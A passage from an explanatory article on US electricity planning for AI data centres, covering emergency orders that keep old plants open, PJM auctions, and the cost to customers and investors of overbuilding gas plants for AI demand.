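An old plant can be worth keeping for two or three summers if it covers a peak that nothing else can, and PJM's failed auctions suggest that some are. But many owners planned to close their plants because the plants were losing money, so customers or taxpayers will have to cover the losses. Each emergency order also makes investors less certain that the market will have room for a new plant. An order that ended when specified replacements opened would create less of this uncertainty.

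Lovins worries most about the cost of overbuilding. Suppose the United States built enough gas plants to supply 100 GW of AI, Ostrovsky's figure for the end of the decade, but demand reached only 50 GW, a level EPRI thought it would probably exceed. At an illustrative $2 billion a gigawatt, the surplus plants would cost $100 billion. The largest cloud companies could absorb that, since it is a little over a quarter of what they planned to spend on AI data centres in 2025. Spread over about 130 million American households, it would be roughly $770 each.

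The surplus plants would still have some value, since they would lower prices and let older plants close. The gas-plant boom around 2000 owed more to deregulation than to forecasts about computers. Several owners went bankrupt afterwards, but others bought the plants cheaply and ran them for years. Investors bore most of the losses because they had built at their own risk. A regulated utility that builds for AI today can usually charge its customers for a plant even if the data centre never opens, unless regulators first make the developer sign a long contract and put up the money.
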